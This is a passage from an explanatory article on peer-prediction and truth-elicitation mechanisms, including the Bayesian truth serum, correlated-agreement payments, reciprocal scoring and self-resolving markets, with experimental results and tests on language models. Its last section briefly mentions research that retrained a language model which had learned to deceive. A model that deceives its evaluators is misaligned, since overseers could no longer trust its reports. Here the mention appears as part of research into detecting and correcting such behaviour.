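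In another experiment, people who were paid to exaggerate claimed to recognise 21 percent of invented items under the serum and 52 percent after signing an oath to tell the truth. Weaver and Prelec also held votes on whether participants should each give $4 to the US National Endowment for the Arts. In the real vote, 44 percent were in favour, compared with 76 percent in a hypothetical vote and 47 percent in a hypothetical vote with the serum. Barrage and Lee had found a weaker effect in a similar experiment in 2010. According to Lehmann, support in their experiment was 40 percent in real votes, 81 percent in hypothetical ones and 66 percent in hypothetical ones with the serum, which did no better than warning people about the bias. A 2022 study by Baillon and colleagues found that the serum made no difference to people's answers about their health, well-being and language skills, though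 it slightly reduced their tendency to accept a pre-selected answer.

Frank and colleagues ran much larger tests online. They asked 3,854 people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50 percent tails. The control group reported 43 percent, and the group that heard about the serum reported 47 percent. In a similar experiment with dice, some participants also saw the current score of each possible answer. Their reports were slightly closer to what fair dice would produce than the reports of participants who had only heard about the scoring, but the difference was not significant. Most of the effect therefore came from being told about the scoring. Coins and dice are a poor test of the theory, because one person's flip of a fair coin gives no information about anyone else's.

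Researchers have also used the serum where they could not check the answers. In a survey of psychologists at major US universities, 2,155 people said whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. To keep the survey anonymous, the researchers paid the rewards to charity, and they told one group that the donations would depend on how truthful their answers were. That group admitted more of most practices. In it, 35 percent admitted reporting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted, compared with 27 percent of the other group, and 1.7 percent admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6 percent. Only two of the ten differences, including the one for unexpected findings, were significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Later surveys produced different estimates of how common the practices are. About two-thirds of the American psychologists admitted leaving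 some of a study's outcome measures out of a paper, compared with 48 percent in an Italian survey and under 10 percent in a German one with differently worded questions.

### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can also help the ministry decide which answer to believe. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed selecting the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one whose actual share most exceeds its predicted share. This method pays nobody, so it gives no incentive to be honest. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page lists work applying the serum to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

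The method can find the right answer when the majority is wrong. Suppose the ministry's files are so flattering that 90 percent of evaluators see High if the reform was good, and 65 percent still see High if it was bad. A majority vote always gives High. If the reform was in fact bad, evaluators who know about this tendency predict on average that about 83 percent will report High. Only 65 percent do, so Low is surprisingly popular and the ministry learns that the reform failed.

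This correction depends on the evaluators knowing how the files affect their peers. If they wrongly believe that signals are right 70 percent of the time in both cases, as in the original example, their average prediction for High is 62 percent. The actual share is 65 percent, so High is surprisingly popular and the method gives the wrong answer.

Even in theory, the method has trouble with three or more possible truths. In *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021) propose an alternative that asks everyone for a probability and asks a few people what they expect the group's average probability to be. With two possible truths, it is enough to ask two people who disagree for this expected average. In the running example, an evaluator that saw High gives a probability of 0.903 that the reform is good and expects the average to be 0.811. One that saw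 Low gives 0.632 and expects 0.782. Each expected average is a mixture of the average if the reform was good and the average if it was bad, weighted by the evaluator's own probability. The ministry can solve the two resulting equations to find that the average should be 0.822 if the reform was good and 0.713 if it was bad. It then checks which of these matches the actual average.

Chen and colleagues prove that this identifies the truth in an infinitely large group, even if the signals are somewhat correlated. It cannot work if all the evaluators have the same information, because their answers together then provide no more information than one evaluator's.

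### Language models as the crowd

Tests on language models have mostly favoured plain majority voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules on groups of four models, drawn from eight older ones such as GPT-4o. It estimated the models' predictions of one another's answers from how often their answers had matched across the whole dataset, instead of asking the models for predictions.

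On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the surprisingly popular rule was less accurate than majority voting in all 16 groups. With the strongest model from each of four families, it scored 88.3 percent against 89.3 for majority voting. The rule did better than majority voting in 15 of 16 groups on UltraFeedback, where the models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Results were mixed when the models predicted whether women in an Indian maternal health programme would listen to their next call. The rule sometimes did much worse on this task, scoring 69.5 percent in one group against 82.6 for majority voting.

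Ai and colleagues give a small example in which the surprisingly popular rule does worse than majority voting. Two models are always right, and two guess between two answers. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. The two reliable models always agree, so each one's answer is easy to predict from the other's. The rule discounts predictable answers, so it picks the wrong one. Overall, it is right three-quarters of the time, compared with seven-eighths for majority voting with random tie-breaking. More generally, Ai and colleagues prove that when models err independently and do no worse than chance, the correct answer has a smaller average lead under the surprisingly popular rule than under majority voting.

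The proof assumes that the answer labels have been shuffled, so that none is more likely in advance. The ministry's question does not meet this assumption, because everyone expects the reform to have been good. Predictions estimated from a whole dataset also cannot show that a particular question misleads most models, and the original method should help most on such questions.

*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (2026) applied several versions of the serum to the verdicts of four models on 871 code-review items. These versions and the surprisingly popular rule were all about one percentage point less accurate than majority voting. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern. The versions of the serum did improve calibration, meaning that the confidence attached to the answers better matched how often they were right. Changing how models vote may have limited value anyway.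 Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found that polling models gave no consistent gain in accuracy over taking a single answer, even with 25 times the compute.

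## Paying for information shared across many tasks

The Bayesian truth serum handles an unknown prior by asking evaluators for predictions. The ministry can instead ask them about many reforms at once. Suppose it has several hundred similar local school reforms to judge. Each evaluator's reports on the other reforms show how often it says High in general. The ministry can use these rates to work out how much agreement would arise by chance, and pay only for agreement beyond that. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced a payment of this kind for questions with two possible answers.

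### Agreement beyond chance

Two evaluators report on the same reform, and each earns 1 if the reports match. The ministry then compares one evaluator's report on a second reform with the other's report on a third, and each evaluator loses 1 if those match. The second and third reforms must differ, because otherwise the penalty would cancel the reward on average.

In the running example, suppose each reform is good with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Honest evaluators match on a shared reform with probability 0.58 and on unrelated reforms with probability 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.529, so each earns the difference, 0.051, on average.

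| What the two evaluators do | Match on the shared reform | Match on unrelated reforms | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.58 | 0.529 | 0.051 |
| Both always say High | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both say High at random, 62% of the time | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0 |
| One is honest, one swaps High and Low | 0.42 | 0.471 | −0.051 |
| Both swap High and Low | 0.58 | 0.529 | 0.051 |

An evaluator that has seen Low still assigns probability 0.553 to its peer reporting High, which is why it lied under output agreement. Here each report counts once toward a reward and once toward a penalty. Reporting Low earns the reward with probability 0.447 and incurs the penalty with probability 0.38, for an expected net gain of 0.067. For reporting High, those probabilities are 0.553 and 0.62, which gives an expected net loss of 0.067.

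High is therefore the better report only if the evaluator thinks its peer is more likely to say High about this reform than about reforms in general. Under the original peer-prediction payments, an evaluator with a prior of 0.9 that saw Low falsely reported High, because it expected its peer to say High with probability 0.618, above the fixed threshold of 0.608. Now it compares 0.618 with the probability that its peer says High about reforms in general, which is about 0.66, so it reports Low. The ministry doesn't need to know anyone's prior, only that evaluators are right more than half the time.

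The threshold also moves when peers misreport. Honesty is still the best response if they change half of their Lows to High, although it then earns only 0.026. Under the original payments, it was the best response only if they changed no more than 12 percent. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a study that modelled how agents learn and found honesty significantly more stable under mechanisms that pay more for honesty than for other strategies.

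Careful work also pays. If the two evaluators are right with probabilities $p$ and $q$, each earns on average

$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\times 0.8\times 0.2$$

An evaluator that raises its accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 doubles its pay to 0.102, even if its peer stays at 0.7. One that reads nothing earns 0. If reading a file costs $10, the ministry must multiply the payments by about 195 to make reading worthwhile, compared with 1,040 for the logarithmic payments in the original method.

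"Always High" is still an equilibrium, because every strategy earns 0 against a peer that always reports High. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each task has a nonzero chance of including a trusted evaluator that reports honestly and is right more than half the time. The ministry doesn't need to know which evaluator that is, but the smaller the chance, the larger the payments must be to make reading worthwhile.

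### More than two answers

Paying for exact matches can fail when answers fall on a scale. Suppose evaluators judge whether a reform failed, had mixed results or succeeded. The table below uses invented numbers. For each pair of signals, it gives the probability that two evaluators see that pair on the same reform minus the probability that they see it on unrelated reforms. Shnayder and colleagues call this the Delta matrix.

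| | Peer sees Failed | Peer sees Mixed | Peer sees Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator sees Failed | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Evaluator sees Mixed | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Evaluator sees Succeeded | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.13 |

Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, honest evaluators earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.22. If both report Failed whenever they see either Failed or Mixed, they also collect the two entries of 0.02 and earn 0.26. Neither gains by doing this alone, but together they earn more by not distinguishing failed from mixed results.

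Neighbouring grades are often correlated in this way. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students on online courses, covering 104 questions. Paying for exact matches makes honesty the best-paid strategy only if, when a student sees one grade, the peer is less likely to have seen each of the others. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

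Their Correlated Agreement mechanism therefore counts two reports as matching whenever their entry in the Delta matrix is positive. Honest evaluators then earn the sum of all the positive entries, 0.26 in the example. Any other pair of strategies also earns a sum of entries from the matrix, which can't exceed the sum of the positive ones. An evaluator that ignores its signal earns nothing, because it gives the same report for every row and its pay is then a sum of whole columns, each of which adds up to zero.

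No strategy can therefore earn more than honesty, but some can earn the same. In the example, Failed and Mixed have the same pattern of signs, so merging them also earns 0.26. This problem affected roughly half of the online-course questions. Shnayder and colleagues prove that for some Delta matrices, no choice of scores in this type of payment makes honesty strictly better than every strategy except relabelling, even if the designer knows the matrix exactly.

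The designer needs to know only the signs of the matrix entries, and can estimate them from the reports. To keep evaluators from influencing their own scores, the ministry would estimate the signs from half the tasks and use them to score the other half. The number of tasks needed for a given precision grows at most with the cube of the number of possible answers, so by that bound a five-point scale needs about 16 times as many tasks as a yes-or-no question.

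### Mutual information as the payment

These payments fit Kong and Schoenebeck's general principle of paying each evaluator the mutual information between its report and its peer's. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment is a special case that uses total variation instead of logarithms.

Call the evaluator's signal $S$, its report $R$ and the peer's report $Y$. The information that $S$ and $R$ together give about $Y$ can be added up in either order:

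$$I(S;Y)+I(R;Y\mid S)=I(R;Y)+I(S;Y\mid R)$$

Here $I(R;Y\mid S)$ is the information that the report gives about $Y$ to someone who already knows the signal. It is zero, because the evaluator makes up its report from its signal and perhaps a coin toss. The last term cannot be negative. Therefore

$$I(R;Y)\le I(S;Y)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, which means no way of misreporting can earn more than reporting the signal. This holds even if the peer is dishonest, so honesty is a best response to anything the peer does. Since mutual information is symmetric, an evaluator that distorts its signal can also lower its peer's pay but never raise it.

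To deal with laziness, Kong and Schoenebeck consider an evaluator that reads only a fraction $\lambda$ of the files and guesses on the rest. The guesses contain no information about the peer's reports, and mixing them in cannot add any, so the evaluator earns at most $\lambda I(S;Y)$. If reading every file would cost $e$ per task, it is left with at most

$$\lambda\,\bigl(I(S;Y)-e\bigr)$$

The evaluator therefore does best to read every file if the information is worth more than the cost of reading, and none otherwise. In the running example, reading half the files and guessing High 62 percent of the time on the others earns about 0.0015, a quarter of the 0.0059 earned by reading them all and reporting honestly. But if the peer guesses on every file, its reports share no information with anyone's, and reading earns nothing. Evaluators therefore read the files only if they expect enough of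 the others to read them too.

### Asking for probabilities

The ministry may prefer probabilities to verdicts. Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021), in *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, describe a payment that Kong and Schoenebeck proposed for this in 2018. It works even for a single task, but the ministry must know the prior, and the signals must be independent given the truth. If one evaluator gives probabilities $r_G$ and $r_B$ that the reform was good or bad, and the other gives $s_G$ and $s_B$, each earns

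$$\ln\left(\frac{r_G\,s_G}{0.8}+\frac{r_B\,s_B}{0.2}\right)$$

Honest evaluators earn 0.0059 on average, which is exactly the mutual information between their signals. But two evaluators that always report that the reform is certainly bad each earn ln 5, or about 1.61.

Using many tasks removes this temptation. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (Kong, Ma and Wu, 2019) gives a version for hospitals that sell diagnoses of medical images. This version subtracts a term for how well forecasts match across different images. With the running example's numbers, honest evaluators earn about 0.012, and two that always say "certainly bad" lose 16.

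Zheng and colleagues also show that it can be harder to pay for a summary than for a full set of probabilities. Suppose the ministry wants only the expected effect of a reform with three or more possible outcomes, and doesn't know exactly how accurate its two evaluators are. If their signals are independent given the truth, no payment that scores each report separately can give them a strict incentive to report the expected effect honestly. The ministry would have to ask for the probability of every outcome.

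### Swapped labels

Two evaluators that both swap High and Low earn as much as honest ones, and a mechanism designed without the prior cannot always prevent this. Suppose 80 percent of reforms are good in one country and 80 percent are bad in another, and evaluators are right 70 percent of the time in both. Honest evaluators in the first country and label-swapping evaluators in the second would both report High 62 percent of the time and match on 58 percent of shared reforms. A mechanism that uses only reports must therefore pay both groups the same. It must also pay label-swapping evaluators in the first country the same as honest ones in the second.

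Suppose that honesty paid more than swapping in both countries. In the first, honest evaluators would earn more than swappers, and so more than honest evaluators in the second country. By the same argument, honest evaluators in the second country would earn more than those in the first. This is a contradiction, so honesty cannot pay more than swapping in both countries.

The ministry could break the tie if it knew that most reforms succeed, or if it had the true answers for a modest number of them. A single evaluator that swaps labels while its peers are honest is also easy to deter, because it loses 0.051 per task under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. Zheng and colleagues give the general requirement that the designer must know enough about the statistics to tell which of an evaluator's answers means High when the others' answers are correctly labelled. With two possible answers, it is enough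 to know that honest evaluators tend to agree.

Kong and Schoenebeck regard collective relabelling as unnatural and risky, because it takes extreme coordination and gains nothing. Models that start by using the labels in their ordinary sense would also lose reward while switching to the swapped convention. For example, if two models each swapped their labels on a random half of the tasks, they would earn no reward.

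### How alike the tasks must be

The theory requires tasks that evaluators cannot tell apart except by their signals. Suppose half of the reforms were in cities and half in villages. Two evaluators could use the place name as a shared cue, reporting High for every city and Low for every village without reading anything else in the files. They would always match on a shared reform and would match on unrelated ones half the time, so each would earn 0.5, about ten times the honest pay.

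The tasks must also be independent. A ministry might treat each municipality as a separate task, since the Finnish school reform reached them in different years. But if the reform was either good everywhere or bad everywhere, honest evaluators would match on different municipalities as often as on the same one, 58 percent of the time, and would earn nothing.

*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) relaxes both conditions. It gives the example of asking whether a restaurant serves alcohol and whether it serves wine, where the answer to one question helps predict the other. Its mechanisms use separate statistics for each task and, where tasks are related, for each pair of tasks. They estimate these statistics from many evaluators' reports, so they need more reports on each task. They also still need other tasks for comparison.

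Most papers also assume that an evaluator uses the same strategy on every task. This assumption is harmless when the payment scores each report separately, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's does. Shnayder and colleagues show that if the tasks are alike and arrive in random order, switching between strategies earns the same on average as mixing them at random. The assumption that each report depends only on the signal for that task matters more. An AI evaluator that read all the files in one session could adjust its report on one reform based on the others, so the ministry would do better to give it each file in a separate session.

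Zheng and colleagues identify exactly when a payment that scores reports separately can give strict incentives for honesty. Given how often the peers give each answer, flat boundaries must separate the beliefs about peers that go with one honest answer from those that go with another. In the running example, the boundary is a 62 percent chance that the peer reports High. The payments that set these boundaries must also vary linearly with the distribution of the peers' reports on other tasks, because the mechanism can use only those reports to set them.

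### How many tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh's incentives hold with only three tasks, but they concern expected pay, and actual pay varies a great deal. Shnayder and colleagues suggest reducing this variation by averaging the penalty over many pairs of unrelated tasks. Even then, an honest evaluator's average pay over 100 reforms has a standard error of about 0.047, almost as large as its expected value of 0.051. It would take about 340 reforms for that expected value to be two standard errors above zero.

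Estimating mutual information is harder still. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof assumes infinitely many questions. With only 100 reforms, two evaluators that guess at random would appear to share about 0.005 on average, because chance patterns in a small sample inflate the estimate. That is nearly as much as the 0.0059 that honest evaluators actually share.

The variation can also affect incentives. Shnayder and colleagues assume that evaluators care about payments in proportion to their size. If the ministry kept only the evaluator with the highest score, a riskier strategy with lower average pay might be more attractive. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) studies a stronger guarantee, under which honesty makes an evaluator more likely to score above any given threshold instead of only raising the average score. It focuses on payments that average simple agreement scores, such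 as Dasgupta and Ghosh's, because the guarantee requires scores with a relatively simple form.

### A single constitution

Zheng and colleagues list forecasting long-term events as an application of peer prediction. Some long-term questions come in large batches, such as whether each of several hundred small school reforms did good over twenty years, but others, such as what effects one country's constitution had, do not.

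The ministry could batch the constitution with other countries' constitutions, but evaluators would recognise each one and have different expectations about it. The outcomes are also not independent, because countries copy one another's constitutions and go through the same wars and recessions. Dividing the question into parts, such as the constitution's effects on courts, elections and growth, has similar problems, because the parts differ in kind and a single event such as a coup could affect them all.

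Hiding the constitution among ordinary reforms would not help either if the evaluators could recognise it. The penalty would still depend on how often peers report High on the other reforms, which is 62 percent of the time. If signals are right 70 percent of the time, an evaluator that starts out 95 percent sure the constitution did good expects its peer to report High with probability 0.66 even after seeing Low itself. That is above 62 percent, so it does better to report High. Honesty about the constitution is the best response only for evaluators whose prior is between about 0.63 and 0.90, so the payment depends on the prior at least as much as the original method does.

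The ministry could instead use a batch of ordinary reforms to find the evaluators whose reports share the most information with other evaluators' reports, and then ask them about the constitution. Their scores on the reforms would give them no reason to be honest about the constitution. The ministry would also have to assume that skill at judging local school reforms carries over to judging constitutions, and it could not use any of these payments to test that assumption.

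## Reciprocal scoring of forecasts that cannot be resolved

Reciprocal scoring needs only one question, so it is better suited to a single constitution than payments that depend on several hundred similar reforms. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Reciprocal Scoring* for forecasts of the distant future and estimates of a policy's effects. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median forecast.

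Questions about a policy's effects need careful wording. Suppose an organiser asks how many people will die in a pandemic if the government requires masks, and how many if it does not. Governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are rising, so a forecaster who thinks masks save lives might still predict more deaths with the requirement. Karger and colleagues therefore tell forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and nothing else changes at first. They also ask for a forecast without the policy and treat the difference as its estimated effect. The ministry could use the same approach to ask how its former pupils would have fared under the old schools.

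### Why forecasters might do the work

In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They all win a large prize if their answers match and get nothing otherwise. There are three simple equilibria, one for each answer, because anyone who is the only one to change their answer loses the prize. The organiser doesn't know which answer careful work would produce.

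Now suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant does. Any answer except 500 million is then certain to lose, so Bob and Charlie do the modelling too. They don't need to know who that participant is, but they must expect everyone who does the modelling to reach the same number.

This argument depends on a prize that a single different answer can destroy. Karger and colleagues instead pay for closeness to a median, and one careful forecaster cannot move the median of a group whose other members all say 0. Forecasters who cared only about the payment could ignore her. Laziness would reduce one group's pay only if more than half of the other group were careful.

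Karger and colleagues also present a model in which forecasters care about both being right and winning the prize. Each forecaster gets an estimate of the true number that is correct on average and becomes more precise with effort. Before getting it, she considers every number equally likely. Her estimate is therefore her best guess both of the truth and of what the others will say, so she reports it. A larger prize leads to more effort.

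Forecasters usually have a prior expectation, however, which gives them a reason to move their reports away from their true beliefs. In the running example, suppose evaluators report the probability that the reform was good, and each receives a penalty equal to the squared distance between its report and the median report of a large separate group. Honest evaluators report 0.903 after seeing High and 0.632 after seeing Low, so if the other group is honest, its median is 0.903 if the reform was good and 0.632 if it was bad. An evaluator that saw Low expects this median to be 0.803 on average, so it does better to report 0.803 than 0.632. One that saw High does better to report 0.877. If both groups keep reasoning this way, the best reports move closer together until everyone reports about 0.87, whatever they saw.

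Evaluators' desire to be right can stop this. If they care equally about being close to the truth and close to the median, their reports settle at about 0.89 after High and 0.73 after Low, so the ministry can still tell a good reform from a bad one.

### Reasons to report something else

Karger and colleagues discuss several ways forecasters might depart from honest, careful work. For example, a forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic about pandemics has a reason to copy its optimism. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased.

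Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using private information. A forecaster who has read an important article in an uncommon language might leave it out of her forecast because she doubts that the other group has seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. But whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median.

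They suggest discouraging laziness by choosing people who value their reputations, requiring everyone to contribute to team discussions, and having outside judges award prizes for the best explanations. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their forecasts in advance. To prevent this, organisers can keep team membership secret, monitor how forecasters reason, and use more than two teams. Most of these safeguards rely on reputation or supervision, because forecasters who arrange to agree can score as well as those who agree after careful thought.

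### A test on questions that resolve

In early June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about 30 June. These included the number of Covid-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Of the 1,479 people who completed the online survey, the researchers kept 1,284, excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks, finished too quickly or gave logically impossible forecasts. For each question, participants gave the five values below which they thought the outcome had a 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 percent chance of falling.

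The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One competed under Brier scoring, a proper scoring rule. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In each of these two groups, the five best forecasters would win $100. In the control group, five people would win $100 by lottery.

| Group | People | Error of the 50 percent forecast | Error of all five forecasts | Median time |
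|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

The errors are group medians on a scale where 0 is the control group's mean error and each unit is one standard deviation of that group's errors, so lower numbers mean greater accuracy. On the main measure, the error of the 50 percent forecast, reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40) and better than no scoring (p = 0.001). Across all five forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring (p = 0.03) but still better than the control group.

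The payment may not explain all of this improvement. People in the reciprocal group read that superforecasters were known to be very accurate, and that accuracy was therefore the best way to win. Tests of the Bayesian truth serum relied on similar assurances. People in the control group were asked for the kind of opinions they would share when talking with friends, which may have discouraged research.

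Participants also seem to have forecast the outcomes without trying to work out where the panel would differ. For new Covid-19 cases in India, the median forecast was about 122,000 in the reciprocal group and 118,000 in the Brier group, but 75,000 among the superforecasters. Karger and colleagues want reciprocal scoring to lead people to forecast the outcome, but these participants had little else on which to base a prediction of the panel's forecast. Experienced forecasters who know one another's habits might behave differently.

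Lehmann points out that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring, in which people try to match an estimate they consider better than their own, than to two similar groups predicting each other. Proxy scoring gives people a stronger reason to be accurate than matching a group of equals would. The superforecasters also competed for prizes based on actual outcomes, although the reciprocal group's instructions said they would score by matching one another. Such prizes could not keep the panel accurate on a question that never resolves.

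### A test on pandemic policies

For their other study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters in the summer of 2020. Over two weeks, the teams predicted US deaths from Covid-19, first assuming no sudden change of policy and then under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median. Members worked alone for four days before they could see their teammates' forecasts and discuss them.

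The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, about 48,000. Their separate estimates for these three policies add up to about 65,000, so they expected the effects to overlap. They thought a $20 billion vaccine prize would save nobody that year. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But the forecasters drew on published epidemiological models and news stories, so the teams may have agreed partly because they had read the same sources.

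In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by an average of 15 percent. The most common reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

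The forecasts of total deaths, which can be checked, were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster gave a 95 percent chance that deaths would stay below 300,000. By 29 September, about 317,000 people had already died that year. These errors do not show that the estimated policy effects were wrong, but the number of lives a policy can save depends partly on how many people would otherwise die.

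The policy effects cannot be checked directly, even in hindsight, so Karger and colleagues compare the forecasters' ranking with later studies of similar policies. One study of 114 regions in Europe found that bans on large gatherings were among the least effective measures and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Both findings fit the forecasters' ranking. But the forecasters considered a stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order described in their study was stricter than most orders US authorities issued. That may be true, but differences in definition also weaken the comparisons that favour the forecasters. Lehmann concludes that Karger and colleagues' study only demonstrates how to use the method.

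### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the separate panel with a later forecaster who has more information. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns

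$$r\ln\frac{q}{q'}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}$$

where $q$ is their forecast, $q'$ is the one before it and $r$ is the final one. A forecaster therefore earns money by improving on the previous forecast, with the final forecast standing in for the truth.

In the running example, suppose the market starts at the prior of 0.8. The first evaluator sees Low and reports its honest probability, 0.632. Later evaluators will take this report into account and add their own evidence, which the first evaluator cannot predict. It therefore expects the final forecast to average 0.632, and its expected payment is 0.076. Unlike an evaluator that must match a separate group, it has no reason to move its report toward the prior.

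But it may have a reason to mislead later evaluators. Suppose it sees High and only one more evaluator will report before the market closes. An honest report earns 0.039 on average, but reporting 0.632, as if it had seen Low, earns 0.041, because the next evaluator believes the false report and lowers its forecast. If two evaluators follow, their evidence corrects more of the error, and the false report earns only 0.015. By Srinivasan and colleagues' general formula, six later evaluators are enough to make honesty best in this example, whatever the current forecast. To have, besides these six, an average of 20 evaluators whose pay depends on the final forecast, the ministry would close the market with probability 1/26 after each report.

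Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, assuming a common prior and signals that are independent given the truth. They note that ordinary prediction markets need the same independence to guarantee honesty. They also point out that evaluators earn nothing if they all repeat the existing forecast.

Evaluators can still profit from a different arrangement, in which the first reports near-certainty that the reform failed and everyone after it repeats that forecast. The first would earn almost ln 5, or 1.61, which it could share with the others, and no evaluator would gain by deviating alone. Honest evaluators can expect to earn at most 0.50 in total, apart from the flat fees.

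Srinivasan and colleagues leave experiments to future work. Lehmann describes two earlier tests of simpler self-resolving markets, which also based payouts on their own prices. In a 2020 experiment, a self-resolving market estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as an ordinary prediction market. But few participants passed the comprehension check, so many may not have understood how the two markets differed. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, self-resolving markets did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and their forecasts on yes-or-no questions were no better than chance.

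### From short questions to long ones

Lehmann's survey concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend any of these mechanisms for science, policy or business yet. Most are too complicated for respondents to understand, so their incentives cannot work as intended. Lehmann also argues that a mechanism should be compared with simply asking people what they think, which often works well. Reciprocal scoring does better than most by these standards, because it is easy to explain and the 2021 experiment included a group that received no reward for accuracy. Lehmann calls the experiment's results very promising.

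Other research has used similar scores to find good forecasters before the outcomes are known. Lehmann describes a 2023 study by Atanasov and colleagues that scored resolved forecasts against outcomes and unresolved ones against the crowd's combined forecast. This identified skilled forecasters better than past accuracy alone, especially when few questions had resolved. The crowd-based scores predicted later accuracy very well in one dataset but hardly at all in another. Lehmann objects to using such data as evidence about incentives, because the forecasters expected to be scored on outcomes. They might have reported something else if they had expected to be scored only on closeness to the crowd.

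*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, and also for judging which explanations are insightful and which precautions would help most. When outcomes are decades away, an organiser has to choose the panel by its members' records on questions that resolve much sooner. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, provides some evidence on whether short-term skill is a good basis for choosing. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

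*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better judges of risk, but people with typical opinions may also find it easier to predict what others think. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about its long-term risks. This error about other participants is not evidence that they misjudged AI.

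Four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer, and the experts remained more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. Under reciprocal scoring, the organiser's choice of panel would therefore affect which answer scored best. An expert scored against superforecasters would have a reason to report a lower risk than she believed, and a superforecaster scored against experts a higher one.

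By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks. Short-term accuracy therefore gave little indication of which side to believe about the longer term. The summary does not compare accuracy with skill at predicting other participants' forecasts, which would have tested reciprocal scoring more directly.

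The results give some support to using a group's median as the target. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

However, the superforecasters did worse on AI progress. Across four benchmarks, they gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results that AI systems later achieved, while the experts gave 24.6 percent. One of these results was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. If participants had been paid according to how close their forecasts were to the superforecasters', one who thought this result likely, but knew that the superforecasters did not, would have earned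 more by hiding her opinion.

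## Peer prediction used to evaluate and train language models

Rewarding respondents for information requires estimating how likely one report is, given another. The mechanisms described so far get this estimate from a known prior, from respondents' predictions or from hundreds of similar tasks. A language model can supply it directly, because it assigns a probability to any text, including a long written argument. Qiu and colleagues presented a scoring method based on these probabilities at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They used it to rank models and to retrain one that had learned to deceive.

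### How the score works

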